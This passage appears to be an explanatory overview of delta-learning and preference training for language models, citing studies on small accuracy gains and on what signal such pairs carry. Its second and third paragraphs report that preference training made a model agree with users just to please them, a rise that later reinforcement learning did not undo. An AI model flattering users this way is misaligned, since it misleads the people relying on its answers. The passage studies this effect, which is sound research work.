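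Other researchers have found less benefit. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the average improvement across several pairs of generating models was only 0.55 points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and 0.14 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. It is also unclear what models learn from the difference. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8B model on maths pairs with every combination of right and wrong final answers. Correctness contributed to the improvement, but much of the useful signal seemed to come from the quality of the reasoning.

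Preference training can teach a model unwelcome behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate at which Olmo 3 7B agrees with users just to please them more than doubled after preference training, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. Training only on the pairs that contrast a large model's response with a small model's produced more of this behaviour than training only on the pairs judged by GPT.

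Geng and colleagues' formula suggests how this could happen. If the larger model flatters users more than the smaller one does, and the student already tends to flatter, the overlap is large and training strengthens that tendency. An edited pair should have fewer accidental differences like this, because one response is a revision of the other. The editing model could still make the tone friendlier whenever it improves a response, so developers need to test the trained language model for traits that none of their aspects cover.
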